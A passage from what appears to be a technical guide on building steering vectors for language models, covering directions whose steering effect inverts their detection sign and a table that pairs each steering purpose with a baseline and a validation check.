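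Occasionally even the expected sign is wrong. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. Texts with the concept project further onto these directions than texts without it, yet adding the directions makes the model express the concept less. A researcher can't detect this from labelled examples alone and has to steer with both signs and read the output.

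### Matching the baseline to the purpose

Whatever the baseline, the differences from individual pairs should point in similar directions, since Braun and colleagues found that this agreement predicts how well steering works. The table lists the most important additional check for each purpose. The first row includes the neutral point because zero may not be neutral, as with the gender direction.

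| Purpose | Baseline | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Rank texts between two poles | the opposite pole | Neutral texts fall between the poles; measure where, instead of assuming zero |
| Move a model's output from one pole to the other | the opposite pole | Texts already at the target pole don't get worse |
| Detect one pole among ordinary texts | neutral text with the same topics and format | Neutral text in a second style gives nearly the same direction |
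| Add a style with no opposite, such as pirate speech | an average over many other styles or general text | A new sample for the average gives nearly the same direction |
| Separate a concept from similar ones | an average over several similar concepts | The direction also works against a similar concept left out of the average |
| Produce the opposite trait | the first trait, or neutral text with new examples of the opposite | Responses show the opposite trait itself, and not only less of the first |
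| Strengthen whichever pole a text already has | none; fit an operator to both poles | Each pole improves when scored separately |
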